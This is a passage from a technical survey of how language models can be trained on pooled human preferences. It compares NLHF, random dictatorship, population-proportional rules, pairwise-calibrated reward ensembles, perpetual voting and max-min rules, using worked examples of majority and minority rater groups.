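The shares used so far have been exact, but a trained preference model only estimates them. Munos and colleagues trained theirs on 92,820 comparisons of text summaries. On a test set of high-confidence comparisons, it agreed with the raters' choices about 78% of the time at its best, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. Such accuracy figures are a poor measure of how well a model captures minority preferences. On the parent's prompt, a perfect preference model would agree with the 60% of raters who are secular and with none of the religious raters.

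Shi and colleagues show that without the penalty, the equilibrium policy still gives only the Condorcet winner as long as the estimates get the direction of each majority right, even if the size is wrong. With the penalty, errors in size also change the policy. For two responses, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the share changes the log-odds by $\varepsilon/\tau$. Suppose the true share is 52%, the model estimates 47%, and the reference odds are even. At $\tau = 0.1$, the probability of the majority's response falls from 55% to 43%. At $\tau = 0.008$, it falls from 92% to 2%.

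Another kind of error comes from the order of the responses. The preference model of Munos and colleagues reads a prompt that labels one summary 1 and the other 2, then outputs a single number. As with some other preference models, nothing in this design makes the estimates for the two orders of a pair add up to 1. Shi and colleagues pointed out this problem but did not measure how far the sums are from 1.

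An example shows how this could affect the parent's prompt. Suppose the network favours whichever response comes first. It estimates 75% for the secular response when that comes first, and 55% for the religious response when that does. Averaging over the two orders gives the correct 60% for the secular response. But if the model's own response always comes first in training, each response looks better than it is. Assume that identical responses score 0.5, and let $q$ be the probability that the opponent gives the secular response. The advantage of giving the secular response is then

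$$-0.05\,q + 0.25\,(1-q),$$

which is zero at $q = \tfrac56$. With no penalty, self-play settles there, and the religious response appears 17% of the time although it loses the real contest. The minority gains by accident, and in a contest that its response should win, the same bias would cost it 17% of the output. A bias that added the same amount to every comparison, including those between identical responses, would do no harm, because it would raise both responses' payoffs equally.

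Besides averaging over the two response orders, developers can train without a preference model. Munos and colleagues describe a version in which a randomly drawn person compares each pair of responses during training. This avoids the preference model's errors, but raters must be available throughout, and the target is still the pooled share of raters who prefer one response to the other.

### Experiments on trained models

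The first test of NLHF on a language model used the task of summarising Reddit posts. Munos and colleagues started every policy from the same reference model and trained each for 10,000 steps. To compare any two policies, they had a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries.

| Trained model | Judge prefers it to the reference model | Judge prefers it to the RLHF model |
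|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play (reference weight 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG, reference weight 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG, reference weight 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD-PG, reference weight 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Always facing the reference model (weight 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The model in the last row beat the reference model 94% of the time but lost to the RLHF model in 85% of comparisons, which shows why the choice of opponent matters. The best NLHF model beat RLHF by about 60 to 40. Munos and colleagues did not claim that NLHF is superior, because they used different learned models for the two methods and had not tuned every setting. These small models from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. The test also contained no groups, since a single judge with one set of instructions stood in for all raters.

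The colour experiments of Maura-Rivero and colleagues included groups but left out most of the complications of real training. The researchers used no KL penalty and took the payoffs from the table of simulated votes instead of a learned preference model. They also encouraged the NLHF-style model to explore, and made 10% of each training batch a uniform sample of the three colours. The close match with theory shows that training can find a maximal lottery when every option comes up often and the shares are known.

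Real training gives no such help to responses that the model rarely writes. A network learns only from the responses it samples, so if the reference model gives a religious answer once in a million attempts, training may never compare that answer with any other. The answer could stay rare even if most raters would prefer it.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* measures performance on the worst prompts in a safety dataset as well as the average. A response won only if a language model preferred it and a separate model rated it safer than the opponent's. On randomly chosen prompts, a Nash-MD model's win rate on its worst quarter of prompts was 49% of its overall average. On its worst eighth, it won about 23% of the time (±8 percentage points), while the best variant trained to avoid bad outcomes reached 37% (±10). The study groups prompts by severity of harm, so a low score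 means that the model handles some prompts badly, and this could be equally true for every rater.

### Results by rater group

A brief search found no study that trains a model with NLHF on PRISM or Community Alignment, two datasets that identify raters, and reports the results separately by rater group. The closest match, *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026), compares Nash-MD with variants meant to withstand changes in the mix of raters. The task is to continue a film review from its first sentence, with 8,000 prompts and eight candidate continuations for each. The three rater groups are artificial. One prefers detailed analysis, another short and decisive text, and the third a balance of strengths and weaknesses. The Bradley-Terry model converts a score for each continuation into each group's preferences, and the groups' weights then vary at random.

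This design is suited to studying rater pools that don't match the users, because the researchers know every group's preferences exactly. But they also chose how much the groups disagree, so the experiment can't show how often NLHF would harm a real minority.

The PRISM dataset provides suitable data from real people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes it as a collection of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models, with demographic information about each person. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses PRISM to compare standard training on all raters with training that uses sortition, the selection of a representative panel by lottery, and notes that public preference datasets rarely contain such detailed information about raters. *MixDPO* (2026) breaks down its PRISM results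 by age, gender, education and employment status. This shows that measurement by group is feasible, but the paper compares DPO with a modified version of DPO and doesn't test NLHF.

However, knowing who the raters are may not be enough. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces Community Alignment, tested whether four preference-learning algorithms could learn preferences for traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression values on PRISM with two Llama models. The algorithms struggled, which the paper attributes to the similarity of the responses people chose between. If none of the responses expresses a group's values, the group's choices can't show that it would prefer one that did.

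Community Alignment also has more data per person, with a median of 67 comparisons against 19 in PRISM. This matters for small groups because a group with 5% of PRISM's participants has about 75 people and, at the median rate, about 1,400 comparisons spread over many prompts.

To test NLHF directly, researchers could train an NLHF model and an RLHF model from the same reference model, then ask new raters from each group to compare the two models' responses, since existing comparisons cover other models' responses. Repeating the training with different values of $\tau$ and different reference models would show how much of a minority's share comes from the raters' preferences and how much from the reference model.

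## Rules that give each group a share

On a prompt with two responses, NLHF produces the minority's favourite only as often as regularisation towards the reference model preserves it. A developer who thinks every group is entitled to a share of the output can make that share the training target. The simplest way is random dictatorship, but it needs information that comparisons do not contain.

### Random dictatorship

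Random dictatorship draws a rater at random and gives that rater's favourite response. With the five raters who compare colours, it answers blue 60% of the time and red 40%. If a first choice scores 1, a second 0.5 and a last 0, each rater who ranks red first gets 0.4 on average, and each who ranks blue first gets 0.8. The average across all five is 0.64, compared with 0.6 for the equilibrium policy, which always answers blue, and 0.7 for RLHF, which always answers red.

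In the job example, where groups of 40%, 35% and 25% produce a majority cycle, the two rules compare as follows.

| Group | Favourite appears, equilibrium | Favourite appears, random dictatorship | Benefit, equilibrium | Benefit, random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| 35% | 20% | 35% | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| 25% | 30% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average rater | 34.5% | 34.5% | 0.50 | 0.51 |

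The worst-served group does better under random dictatorship, and the average barely changes.

Random dictatorship also gives raters no reason to lie. A rater who is drawn gets whatever she named, and otherwise her answer has no effect, so she can never do better than naming her true favourite. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that when there are three or more options, random dictatorship is the only rule that counts every voter equally, never lets a voter gain by misreporting her ranking, and never picks an option if there is another that every voter prefers to it.

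The equilibrium policy lacks this protection. In the job example, the 35% group's true ranking is B, C, A. If the group reports C, B, A instead, C beats each of the other responses by 60% to 40%, so the policy always gives C and the group's benefit rises from 0.35 to 0.5.

Kim and colleagues give a more extreme example. Three groups of almost equal size have the favourites $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and each group splits evenly between the other two responses. If the groups make up 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% of raters, $y_1$ narrowly beats both others and the equilibrium policy always outputs it. If everyone in the third group instead claims to prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$, the preferences form a cycle in which $y_2$ beats $y_1$ by a wide margin and the other two contests are nearly tied. The probability of $y_3$ in this cycle increases with the margin between the other two responses, so the third group's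 misreporting raises the probability of its favourite from 0% to 94%.

Paid raters who judge unfamiliar prompts have little reason to coordinate like this, but organised users of a public voting site might do so. Random dictatorship would stop them from gaining by submitting false rankings, but they could still gain by recruiting more voters or opening extra accounts.

The rule's main drawback is that it ignores every response a rater ranks below first, including the compromise response on the parent's prompt. The loss can be much larger when a model can write very many responses. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite that is worthless to the other 99, and all of them rank the same excellent answer second, at 90% of the value of their favourite. Random dictatorship never gives that answer, and the average rater gets 1% of the value of her favourite. The equilibrium policy always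 gives that answer, because 99 of the 100 raters prefer it to any one of the favourites.

Extreme favourites also get their share unless the developer excludes them, and so does any favourite that a careless rater picked by mistake.

### A majority winner or a share for everyone

A developer might hope to combine the two approaches by giving each group some share while always respecting a clear majority. The parent's prompt shows that this is impossible. Sixty per cent of raters prefer the secular response, so it is the Condorcet winner. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner gives it all the probability, which leaves the religious response with

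$$\frac{\pi(\text{religious})}{w_{\text{religious}}} = \frac{0}{0.4} = 0$$

of the share that its supporters' numbers would justify. The rule therefore fails even a requirement to give each group a tenth, or a thousandth, of a proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove the general result with this argument, which works for any contested majority.

The conflict disappears if a Condorcet winner only has to appear often, not always. For example, a developer could use the equilibrium policy half the time and random dictatorship the other half. The parent's prompt would then get the secular response 80% of the time and the religious one 20%. Every group would get at least half its proportional share, and a Condorcet winner would get at least half the output. But raters could sometimes gain by lying, which they can't do under random dictatorship, and the developer would still need to know their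 favourites.

With two responses, the share of raters who prefer a response is also the share who like it best, but with three, pairwise percentages may not show how many raters like each response best. In the first of two populations described by Kim and colleagues, equal thirds of the raters rank the responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$; $y_2, y_1, y_3$; and $y_3, y_1, y_2$. In the second, two thirds rank them $y_1, y_2, y_3$ and one third rank them $y_3, y_2, y_1$. In both populations, two thirds of raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_1$ to $y_3$, and $y_2$ to $y_3$. Random dictatorship would give each response a third of the time in the first population but would never give $y_2$ in the second. A method that uses only the pooled percentages cannot match random dictatorship in both populations.

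### Bounding the size of each group

Kim and colleagues therefore designed a rule that approximates proportional shares from pooled comparisons, without labels for each rater's group. They call this aim population-proportional alignment. A group here is all the raters who like the same response best.

The rule starts from the fact that a response can't have more devoted supporters than it has votes in its worst contest. Let $w_i$ be the share of raters whose favourite is $y_i$. These raters choose $y_i$ over any alternative $y$, and some others may choose it too, so

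$$P(y_i \succ y) = w_i + \sum_{k \ne i} w_k\,P_k(y_i \succ y) \ge w_i,$$

where $P_k$ gives the preferences of the group that likes $y_k$ best. This holds against every alternative, including the strongest one. The group's size is therefore at most

$$u_i = \min_{y \ne y_i} P(y_i \succ y).$$

The policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its bound:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

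In the colour example, the worst result is 60% for blue, 40% for red (against blue) and 0% for green (against red). These bounds add up to 100%, so the policy answers blue 60% of the time and red 40%, as random dictatorship would. In the job example, the worst results of A, B and C are 40%, 35% and 25%, so the rule again recovers the sizes of the groups.

The rule can only approximate the shares when several populations fit the same percentages. For the two populations above, it gives the following output.

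| Response | Share who like it best, first population | Share who like it best, second population | Worst result | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 33% | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| $y_2$ | 33% | 0% | 33% | 25% |
| $y_3$ | 33% | 33% | 33% | 25% |

Whichever population is the real one, every group gets at least three quarters of its proportional share. This illustrates a general guarantee. Since $u_i$ is never smaller than $w_i$,

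$$\frac{\pi(y_i)}{w_i} \ge \frac{1}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

The developer can calculate the right-hand side from the percentages, so she knows how much each group is sure to get without knowing who is in it.

The guarantee can become weak when there are many responses. Suppose raters split 50/50 on every pair among $M$ responses. These comparisons don't distinguish the responses, so the safest policy gives each a probability of $1/M$. But half the raters might rank the same response first while the other half rank it last. The first half's favourite then gets only $2/M$ of its proportional share, which is 2% when there are 100 responses. Kim and colleagues use this example to prove that no method that learns only from pooled comparisons can guarantee more than $2/M$ for every population.

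### Compromises, lies and copies

The approximation has the useful side effect of favouring compromises, because a response that does reasonably well in every contest has a high bound even if few people like it best. In the version of the parent's prompt where 45% of raters like the secular response best, 45% the religious one and 10% a combined response, the combined response beats each of the others by 55 to 45. If the 10% split evenly between the secular and the religious response, the bounds are 45%, 45% and 55%. The combined response then gets 38% of the output, compared with 10% under random dictatorship, while the secular and religious responses get 31% each, compared with 45%.

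Kim and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies four axioms. Two of them, Pareto efficiency and proportional shares in the approximate sense above, follow almost directly from the construction. For example, if every rater prefers some other response to $y_i$, then $u_i = 0$ and $y_i$ never appears.

Another axiom, monotonicity, requires that a response never lose probability when some raters move it up their rankings. The rule of Kim and colleagues satisfies it, because moving a response up can only raise that response's bound and lower the bounds of others. NLHF violates it. In the job example, suppose 5% of raters change their ranking from C, A, B to C, B, A. The equilibrium policy then gives A 56% of the time instead of 50%, even though A only moved down. The rule of Kim and colleagues gives A 38% of the time instead of 40%.

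The last axiom limits what a group can achieve by lying. Whatever group $k$ reports, the other groups still support their own favourites, so the bounds of those responses add up to at least $1 - w_k$. The group therefore can't raise its favourite's probability above

$$\frac{u_k}{u_k + 1 - w_k} \le \frac{1 + w_k}{2}.$$

In the example with three nearly equal groups, the lie that raised the probability of $y_3$ from 0% to 94% under NLHF raises it from 33% to 37% under this rule, and no lie could raise it above 43%. This limit is weaker than the protection in Gibbard's theorem, because a group may still gain something by lying. It also applies only to the group's favourite, although a group might lie to make its second choice more likely.

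The four axioms do not require immunity to clones, and the rule does not have it. Suppose the parent's prompt has one secular response and two wordings of the religious one, and raters choose at random between the two wordings. Each religious wording wins 40% of its comparisons with the secular response, so the bounds are 60%, 40% and 40%. Together, the religious wordings get 57% of the output, although only 40% of raters prefer the religious answer. With ten religious wordings, they would get 87%. To prevent this, a developer would have to combine responses with the same meaning before applying the rule, and her decisions about which ones to combine would affect every group's share.

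### From proportional shares to the majority winner

For developers who want to give majorities more weight, Kim and colleagues add a parameter $\beta \ge 0$:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i\,e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j u_j\,e^{\beta u_j}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is the original rule. As $\beta$ grows, probability moves towards the response with the highest bound. On a prompt with two responses, the majority's share of the output grows as follows.

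| $\beta$ | Output when 60% prefer a response | Output when 51% prefer a response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 51% |
| 5 | 80% | 53% |
| 10 | 92% | 56% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 74% |

As $\beta$ grows, the policy approaches minimax, the voting rule that picks the response whose lowest vote share against any other response is highest. If there is a Condorcet winner, minimax picks it, because no other response wins more than half the votes in its worst contest. But minimax can differ from the equilibrium policy. In the job example, minimax always gives A, whose lowest share is 40%, while the equilibrium policy mixes all three responses. A developer who raises $\beta$ to respect majorities therefore also loses the mixture when majority preferences form a cycle.

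For the same $\beta$, a wide majority gets a much larger share of the output than a narrow one. With two responses, giving the majority's response 90% of the output requires a $\beta$ of about 9 if the majority is 60%, and about 108 if it is 51%. This seems reasonable for a rule meant to favour clear majorities without ignoring half the raters. It also avoids the sudden switch at 50% under the unregularised equilibrium.

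### Tests against RLHF and NLHF

Kim and colleagues compared the three methods on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from the rankings and calculated a policy for each method. They measured how often people preferred the policy's recommendation to a randomly chosen film. They also scored each policy's proportionality by the group that did worst relative to its size. A score of 1 means that the policy recommended every film at least as often as people ranked it first.

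| Method | Preferred to a random film | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule, $\beta = 0$ | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional rule, largest $\beta$ tested | 77.8% | 0 |

The proportional rule gave every group at least about half its share, but its recommendations beat random choice much less often. The zeros for RLHF and NLHF are less informative than they seem, because a policy scores zero if it leaves out even one film that somebody ranked first. A policy that served 19 of 20 groups perfectly would score the same as one that served only one.

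Groups gained less by misreporting their preferences than the constructed examples suggest. Misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and less than 0.1 under the proportional rule with $\beta = 1$. NLHF can be very easy to manipulate when contests are nearly tied, but contests between these films evidently weren't usually that close.

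Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They first trained a network to find the rival that most often beats each response, which gives the bound $u_i$, and then trained the policy to match the resulting probabilities. In a test with ten colours and 1,000 simulated raters, the model trained with the proportional rule scored 0.09 for proportionality, compared with 0.00 for a model trained with DPO, the variant of RLHF without a separate reward model. Simulated raters preferred the proportional model's answers to the original model's 62% of the time, and preferred the DPO model's answers to the original's 86% of the time.

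A second test used 52,000 prompts and two artificial groups with 80% and 20% of the raters. The groups disagreed about whether answers should suit a primary-school pupil or a PhD student, or whether they should be friendly or unfriendly.

| Disagreement | Proportional rule, $\beta = 0$ | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Level of expertise | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Friendliness | 0.50 | 0.38 |

With only two kinds of response, the theory predicts a score of 1 for the proportional rule. The trained model scored far lower, and on expertise it hardly differed from DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the language model that classified the answers, but training also penalized the model for moving away from the reference model. They did not train a language model with NLHF, so the only direct comparison with NLHF is on the films.

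### An ensemble of reward models

Instead of estimating the size of each group, a developer can train several reward models that disagree as often as raters do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a collection an ensemble and give each reward model $r_j$ a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses,

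$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')\big] = P(y \succ y').$$

On the parent's prompt, reward models with 60% of the weight would score the secular response higher, and the rest would favor the religious one. The developer trains a separate policy for each reward model and, whenever a user sends a prompt, can draw a policy at random in proportion to its reward model's weight. This amounts to random dictatorship among a few artificial raters. Adding paraphrases of the religious response should affect this method much less than it affects Kim and colleagues' rule, because a reward model usually scores paraphrases alike.

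The ensemble needs no information about who the raters are, but it needs several raters for each pair and a record of how they split, instead of only the majority's choice. It also can't recover information that the percentages lack. The two populations with identical percentages correspond to two perfectly calibrated ensembles. Drawing a policy from one ensemble gives $y_2$ a third of the time, while drawing from the other never gives it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on pairs does not guarantee that each response is the top choice of the right share of reward models. That guarantee would require raters to rank several responses or pick the best of them.

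Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known percentages, but a small ensemble can come close. Imagine copying the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen raters and giving each the same weight. If a share $p$ of all raters prefers a response, the expected squared error of the sample's share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

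At least one sample does as well as the average, so about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ reward models are enough for an ensemble with an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, however many raters there are.

That may not be close enough for a small minority. With eight reward models, the bound allows a typical error of 18 percentage points, and eight randomly chosen raters would include nobody from a 5% group about two thirds of the time. The average error can be low even if the group has no reward model of its own.

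Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that reflect extreme views while keeping the ensemble nearly calibrated. They treat a reward model as an outlier if it disagrees with randomly drawn raters several times as often as the best possible reward model does. This could exclude harmless minorities too. Suppose 10% of raters disagree with the other 90% on every pair. A reward model that matched the minority would disagree with a random rater 90% of the time, compared with 10% for one that matched the majority. If the developer removed reward models with more than five times the lowest rate of disagreement, none that matched the minority would remain. Real groups also disagree internally, which makes the ratio smaller, but the test still measures how unusual a view is, not whether it is harmful.

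To build an ensemble in practice, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the raters' percentages, train the next on the errors that remain, and adjust all the weights after each addition. They tested the method with Llama 3 8B on four datasets, one of which used simulated raters. Ensembles of two to four reward models matched the raters' splits on new prompts better than any single reward model could if it had to pick a winner for every pair. Improvements levelled off at about six models.

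That is a low bar, since a single reward model that only picks winners is off by 40 points on every 60/40 pair. A Bradley-Terry reward can also predict a split from the size of the reward gap, but the test did not compare the ensembles with such predictions. The reward models ranked responses differently, which suggests they had learned distinct preferences. But the researchers could not tell from the datasets whether those preferences belonged to real groups. They also selected high-scoring responses from an existing model instead of training a full set of policies.

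### Sharing out decisions over time

All these methods divide the probability among responses on each prompt. A developer could instead give one response all the probability on each prompt, but have different groups win on different prompts. NLHF can't do this, because its equilibrium has to be unbeatable on every prompt separately.

Martin Lackner introduced the study of such rules in 2020 under the name perpetual voting. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of friends who decide every week where to go, knowing what each of them wanted in earlier weeks but not what they will want later. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, describe a family of rules that give more weight to voters who have often lost. Under one of these, Perpetual PAV, a voter who has got her way $s$ times has a weight of

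$$\frac{1}{s+1}.$$

Suppose three secular and two religious raters disagree on five prompts in a row.

| Prompt | Total weight for the secular response | Total weight for the religious response | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Secular |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Religious |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | Secular |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Tie, broken for secular |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 | Religious |

The groups win three and two prompts, in proportion to their sizes, and breaking the tie the other way gives the same totals. Lackner called this property simple proportionality. It applies when preferences stay the same, everyone approves of exactly one option, and there are as many decisions as voters.

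Prompts on which everybody agrees can upset the balance. Suppose 60 secular and 40 religious raters first agree on 95 prompts, so that each rater has a weight of $1/96$. If the two groups then start to disagree, the secular side wins the next 48 prompts before the groups' total weights are equal. The 95 agreed prompts count as wins for both groups, so each further win reduces the majority's weight only slightly. A developer who used Perpetual PAV on a chatbot's prompts would therefore have to count only the contested ones.

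Lackner's axiom of independence of uncontroversial decisions rules out this effect. His bounded dry spells axiom requires a limit on how many times in a row a voter can lose. Perpetual PAV satisfies neither axiom. Perpetual Consensus, a more complicated rule, satisfies both, along with simple proportionality. But limits on losing streaks may not help much with a large panel. Under Perpetual Reset, which adds 1 to a voter's weight after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win, one of $n$ voters can lose up to $2n-3$ times in a row, which is 1,997 prompts for a panel of 1,000 raters.

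Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, extend proportionality to groups that agree only some of the time. Under their axioms, a group that makes up 40% of voters and agrees on half the decisions should be satisfied with at least 20% of all decisions. The guarantee covers every set of voters who share an approved option, so the developer doesn't have to define the groups.

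How much this protects a group depends on what counts as satisfying it. Under the weaker axioms, a decision counts if any member of the group approves of it, so each member may approve of only a few. The stronger axioms require at least one member to approve of the full number of decisions the group is owed. A rule called Sequential Phragmén meets a weaker axiom and makes decisions one at a time. Proportional Approval Voting meets the strongest axiom that Chandak and colleagues study but requires all the preferences in advance, a condition that a developer with a fixed list of contested prompts could meet.

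They also tested these rules on the Moral Machine survey's ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars. They trained a preference model for each country, had the models vote on new dilemmas and used their rules to combine the votes. The rules spread satisfaction more equally across groups than following a single model trained on responses from all the countries. This test is closer to NLHF than a committee election is, because learned models voted in place of people.

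The rules also count every win equally, so a minority might win the prompts about recipes and lose those about religion, which may matter more to it. Lackner and Maly mention storable votes, an alternative that lets people save votes for decisions they care about but requires them to plan strategically. Like taking turns, balancing wins across the whole list does not guarantee a fair share to a user who asks only a few of the prompts.

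### One random policy or a choice of policies

Users can avoid most of these compromises if they can choose which policy answers them. If parents could choose between a secular and a religious policy, all of them could get the response they prefer, whereas a random 60/40 policy gives it to 52% of them. Parents would no longer compete for a share, so the conflict between a majority winner and proportional output would not arise on this prompt.

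Choice helps only if one of the available policies suits the user. An ensemble of eight policies may include none that suits a 5% group, whose members would then choose the least bad one. Developers can go further and personalise the model to each user. The survey by Halpern and colleagues explains that one person supplies too few comparisons to train a separate model, so these methods usually describe each user's preferences as a combination of a few components learned from many people. Those components may fit common differences between users better than the unusual preferences of a small group.

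Some systems guess what a user wants instead of asking. If the guess is right with probability $q$ for both groups of parents, the average parent gets her preferred response with probability $q$. For the average parent, guessing does better than the random policy if $q$ is above 52%, and better than always giving the majority's preferred response if $q$ is above 60%. For religious parents, guessing does better than the random policy if $q$ is above 40%. These figures don't include the harm of a wrong guess, which may insult someone by treating her as typical of her religion or nationality. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that language models often produce stereotyped or inconsistent answers when told to adopt a group's viewpoint.

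The main objection to personalisation is that people may see only what they already believe. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues want ensembles to be small partly because a few policies shared by many people are less likely to create echo chambers than a model tailored to each person. A random policy reduces this risk further, because a user who asks many questions will meet views she would not have chosen.

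This objection is stronger for some prompts than for others. A religious parent who wants help explaining a death to her child gains little from an unexpected secular answer. Someone asking about capital punishment is forming a view on a public issue and might benefit from the strongest arguments on both sides. For such prompts, a system can draw responses from all its policies and show them together, or combine them into one statement. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly sensitive issues a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views, although even neutral wording can contain a hidden bias.

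Many users will never state a preference, so a system that doesn't guess one needs a default policy for them. If most people keep the default, the developer's choice between majority rule, proportional shares and some other standard still determines most of what a minority sees.

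## Rules that protect the worst-served group

A proportional rule gives a group with 5% of the raters about 5% of the output, which is little help if the other 95% serves its members badly. The max-min rule selects the policy that maximizes the expected benefit of the group that benefits least, regardless of that group's size. It rests on Rawls's argument for giving priority to the worst position.

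### The rule on two profiles

In the colour example, two raters rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. A rater's first choice scores 1, her second 0.5 and her last 0. The rule never picks green, because everyone prefers red to it. If the policy answers red with probability $r$ and blue otherwise, each red-first rater gets an average score of $r$ and each blue-first rater gets $1 - 0.5r$. As $r$ rises, the red-first score rises and the blue-first score falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at $r = \tfrac23$.

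| Rule | Red / blue output | Each red-first rater | Each blue-first rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 100 / 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Equilibrium policy | 0 / 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Random dictatorship | 40 / 60 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Max-min rule | 67 / 33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On this profile the max-min rule beats the equilibrium policy on average benefit as well as on its treatment of the minority.

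In the job example, with its groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, each response is worth 1 to one group, 0.5 to another and 0 to the third. The three groups' benefits therefore add up to 1.5 under any policy, so the worst-served group can get at most 0.5. Giving each response a third of the time provides every group with 0.5. The worst-served group got 0.35 from the equilibrium policy and 0.45 from random dictatorship.

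The max-min policy also solves a constant-sum game, but the opponent in this game picks a group, whereas NLHF's opponent picks a response. In the colour example, the opponent's best strategy is to pick the red-first group a third of the time and the blue-first group two thirds of the time. With those weights, red and blue each give an average benefit of $\tfrac23$ and green gives less, so no policy can guarantee both groups more than $\tfrac23$. The weights depend only on the groups' benefits, not on their sizes of 40% and 60%.

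### What a very small group can do

If one rater put red first and 99 put blue first, the max-min rule would still answer red two thirds of the time. The average benefit would be 0.67, compared with 0.99 for always answering blue.

A group that is hard to please has even more influence. On the parent's prompt about a grandparent's death, suppose 1% of raters get 0.2 from a rhyming response that everyone else finds worthless, and nothing from the secular or religious response. To make the lowest benefit as high as possible, the rule gives the rhyme 71% of the time, which leaves each of the three groups with $\tfrac17$. Without the 1%, the secular and religious groups would each get 0.5. If the 1% got nothing from any response, the lowest benefit would be zero under every policy, and the rule could not choose between policies unless the developer added Sen's tie-break.

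This matters because developers often get their groups from a clustering algorithm. A cluster of careless raters or coordinated accounts gets as much protection as the majority if it is recognised as a group. Clustering can also leave a real minority unprotected. Suppose an algorithm divides 60 secular and 40 religious raters into two clusters of 50, and one cluster contains 26 religious raters. The rule then splits the output 50/50, because that cluster does worse if the secular response appears more often. If two of its religious raters were swapped for secular ones from the other cluster, both clusters would have a secular majority, and the rule would always give the secular response.

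A developer can keep some priority for badly served groups while still counting heads, by maximising a power mean of the groups' benefits:

$$\Big(\sum_g w_g\,u_g(\pi)^{q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$ this is the average benefit. As $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product of everyone's benefits, and as $q$ falls towards $-\infty$ it becomes the lowest benefit. *Projection Optimization* (2025) proves that max-min training is the limiting case of a family of aggregation rules of this kind. On the parent's prompt with equal stakes, the optimal policies are the lotteries $x^k/(x^k + (1-x)^k)$, with $k = 1/(1-q)$, which are the same lotteries that followed from Saunders's criticism of May's theorem earlier.

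| $q$ | Output for a 40% minority | Output for a 1% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average benefit) | 0% | 0% |
| 0 (product) | 40% | 1% |
| −1 | 45% | 9% |
| −∞ (max-min) | 50% | 50% |

Ahmed and Ghasemi propose maximizing the product of the parties' benefits as a remedy for unfairness to minorities. Economists call this product Nash social welfare. It is unrelated to the Nash equilibrium in NLHF, though both are named after John Nash. This protection slows learning, because Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that in the worst case, an algorithm that learns from repeated comparisons has a total shortfall from the best policy that grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) show how to train a single policy to maximize the average, the product or the lowest benefit when the developer knows which party made each comparison.

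Another option is to set a floor, meaning a minimum benefit for each protected group. Brodkey and colleagues describe work by Latham and Moharrami that maximises the population's benefit subject to this floor. A floor of 0.25 on the parent's prompt would give 75% secular and 25% religious responses, however few religious raters there were. But the developer has to choose the floor, and if enough groups are hard to please, there may be no policy that meets every floor.

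### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the max-min rule into RLHF. They begin with a theorem about why a single reward model is not enough. A reward fitted to pooled comparisons aims at the average of the groups' preferences. Let $\phi^*$ be its parameters and $\phi^*_u$ those of a reward fitted to group $u$ alone. Then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi^*_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-w_u)}{4D},$$

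where $w_u$ is the group's size, $D$ bounds the size of the features that describe a response, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's preferences stand out. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is just the distance between their preferences, so in an 80/20 population the bound is four times as large for the minority. A second step converts this mismatch into a minimum loss of reward, compared with a policy trained for the group alone.

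Chakraborty and colleagues call this theorem an impossibility result, but it is narrow. When groups want opposite things, every shared policy, including the max-min policy, gives some group less than its own policy would. The theorem shows that pooling leads to worse results, mainly for small and unusual groups.

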